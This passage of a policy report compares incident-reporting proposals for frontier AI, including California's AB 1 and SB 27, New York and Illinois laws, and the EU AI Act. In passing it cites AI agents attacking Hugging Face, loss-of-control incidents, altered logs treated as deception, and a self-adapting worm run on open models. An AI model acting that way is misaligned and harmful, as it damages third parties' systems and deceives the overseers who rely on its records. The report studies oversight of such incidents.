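The most direct attempt to change the reporting rules is AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026. Its co-sponsors are two advocacy groups, the Secure AI Project and Calvin's employer, Encode AI. Her office says in *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met SB 53's reporting threshold.

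AB 1 would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report to the government instead of 15 days. If lives were at imminent risk, they would have one hour to tell an authority instead of 24.

OpenAI knew by 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under AB 1 its report would have been due by 22 July, when it knew far less than METR and Redwood Research would find in August. A report written in a day will often contain errors, so the short deadline makes sense only if the developer must also send a fuller account later, as Arnold and Llerena propose. SB 53 allows amendments but does not require them, and Bauer-Kahan's office does not list a duty to update reports among AB 1's changes.

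A 24-hour deadline would also make it more important to define "discovery". Under the present law, a company that takes three days to decide whether odd behaviour was an incident still has plenty of time to file. With a 24-hour deadline, that company could file late if discovery meant first noticing the behaviour.

AB 1 would change which companies count as large. SB 53 counts companies with revenue above $500 million, whereas AB 1 would count those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Under SB 53, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing does not have to send Cal OES internal-use summaries unless an affiliate has enough revenue, even though its models are used only internally. AB 1 would close this gap. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes this part of the bill as extending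 California's rules to more companies and to model development.

Large developers would also have to let state-assigned evaluators work inside their companies. This could improve the evidence more than any change to the incident form. Evaluators who owe their jobs to the state would have less reason to accept limits like those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood. They could also notice incidents that the company had missed or decided not to report.

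Outside assessors would benefit most if the evaluators could publish their findings. If the findings go only to Cal OES, the state will have much better evidence, but everyone else will have to rely on the state's account of them. Bauer-Kahan's office has described the evaluators as independent oversight without saying what they may tell the public.

AB 1 would let Cal OES issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one. If agents had found a flaw in software that thousands of companies use, an order could presumably make the developer warn those companies. The warning might come within days, far sooner than an annual report. But officials would probably save such orders for emergencies, and most incidents that interest researchers are not emergencies by the time anyone understands them.

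Bauer-Kahan's office mentions no change to the Public Records Act exemption or the annual report in its description of AB 1. If both stay as they are, the main effect of the wider definition for outsiders will be a higher incident count in each annual report. That would still be an improvement, because Cal OES could safely give more detail about 30 incidents than about two.

California normally does not let a committee act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, which for AB 1 is 7 January 2027. Newsom will have left office by then, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would decide whether to sign it. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that he supports new AI rules, but not that he has endorsed AB 1. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, so the first annual report on a full year under the new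 definition could appear in January 2029. A two-thirds vote in each house could make the law take effect immediately.

### Other California bills

AB 1 is one of more than a dozen AI bills introduced on the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The best known bill is Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit how much computing power companies can use to have AI models build better ones.

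SB 27 would also require frontier developers to publish monthly reports. According to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the reports would cover the developers' models and how the developers divide computing power between safety research and advancing the technology. Independent evaluators would verify them. Outsiders would wait weeks instead of months for the results and would not need permission to read them.

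These could make incident counts easier to interpret, though they would not be incident reports themselves. If a company also had to publish how much work its agents did each month, a researcher could calculate an incident rate. White does not mention such a requirement. The bill's limits on computing power are likely to be much more contentious than its monthly reports, and if the limits fail, the reports could fail too.

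California has already passed one law that may increase the supply of qualified evaluators. The Legislature approved SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on independent assessments of AI risks, on 31 August (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026). Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Independent assessors could reveal a lot about a company's safety practices, but a framework for assessments does not by itself require anyone to report an incident.

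### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. A company that decides it need not report an event to California will probably decide the same for New York and Illinois, so the additional laws add few reports of new events. But they do let officials in three states interpret the same definition. If New York decided that altered logs count as deception, a developer would find it awkward to argue the opposite in California.

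New York sets a shorter reporting deadline than California. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasted New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days while both laws were still bills, and New York kept the 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the final agreement in December 2025, she said the period would start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If so, part of the advantage could disappear, because a company that investigates for a month before reaching a conclusion might report later than one that has 15 days from discovery.

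Hochul also announced a new AI office within New York's Department of Financial Services that would assess large developers and issue annual reports. A financial regulator has experience examining reluctant companies, which is an advantage over an emergency agency. But the office's annual reports would have the same weakness as California's if they contained only totals.

California is not the only state that restricts what officials may do with assessments of internal use. Arnold and Llerena give the example of an Illinois agency that receives a report of worrying deceptive behaviour but cannot share it. Each state could receive a warning about the same unreleased model, and perhaps none of them could tell the people best placed to assess it.

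John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three states in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. His argument supports better incident reports more clearly than it supports AB 1's evaluators and emergency orders, because those go well beyond disclosure.

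In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that smaller, freely available models need independent incident reporting too. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The frontier laws would not require anyone to report an attack by that worm if its model fell below the computing threshold. An extended SB 53 could not realistically be enforced against everyone who runs an open model, so a reporting system for these incidents would probably have to depend on victims and researchers instead of developers.

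### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires more from the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

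Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. The first report can be brief. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report should cover the chain of events, the root cause and any safeguards that failed. California could copy this sequence to get both an early warning and a detailed report later.

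GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. Those authorities may know much more about it than Cal OES does, but they still depend heavily on OpenAI's account because, as GovAI also notes, the EU does not require an independent investigation.

The public sees little of what is reported under the EU's AI Act, which does not require the AI Office to publish incident reports. EU authorities must also protect confidential information. The Act does give a formal role to a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models, but panel members must keep what they learn confidential.

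Article 78(5) of the act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed an agreement with them to protect it. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for the United States to learn about threats to its own security with little effort. It would be less useful to independent assessors, because the article covers only regulatory authorities. Even Britain's AI Security Institute might have trouble qualifying by itself, since it does research and has no power to regulate companies.

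### Leaks and federal preemption

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. State-assigned evaluators could learn how a company monitors its models and take that knowledge to a competitor if they later moved there. Sharing reports with allies would put copies on more computers. The safest approach is to share different information with different readers. An allied institute may need the technical details, while a researcher who tracks trends needs only the date, the kind of incident and whether the company has fixed the cause. None of the main proposals covers this in much detail.

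Congress could make much of this irrelevant. In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft has not become law, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but the next one could take up the idea.

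OpenAI's request and AB 1 are both meant to cover models before release, because the worst incidents of 2026 happened at that stage. But a law about training and internal tests is also the easiest to describe as "targeting the development" of models, so the more California improves SB 53's coverage of that stage, the more of the law Congress might override with a rule worded this way.

OpenAI favours "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that later become a national standard. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, expects a chance to pass a national law early in 2027. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out in August that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before. A federal law with good public reporting would serve assessors better than 50 different state forms. But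 if Congress blocked state laws before settling the details of a federal one, assessors could lose even the annual count.

| Proposal | Would developers report more events? | Would reports contain more? | Would outsiders see the information sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES guidance and a fuller form | Some, if the guidance takes a broad view | Only if developers answer voluntarily | Only if a developer agrees to publication |
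| Quarterly counts from Cal OES | No | No | Yes, but only totals |
| OpenAI's requests | Yes, if the law made its serious incidents reportable | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Arnold and Llerena's proposals | Yes, many more | Yes, through regulations and investigations | Yes, where officials choose to publish or share |
| ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Yes | Evaluators could add much more | In emergencies; otherwise it depends on what evaluators may publish |
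| Becker's SB 27 | Not its main purpose | Monthly reports on models and computing power | Yes, every month, though not about incidents as such |
| New York's 72-hour deadline | No, because the definition is the same | No | No, because only the state hears sooner |
| EU-style reporting | Yes | Yes, including root causes and updates | No, apart from experts bound to confidentiality |
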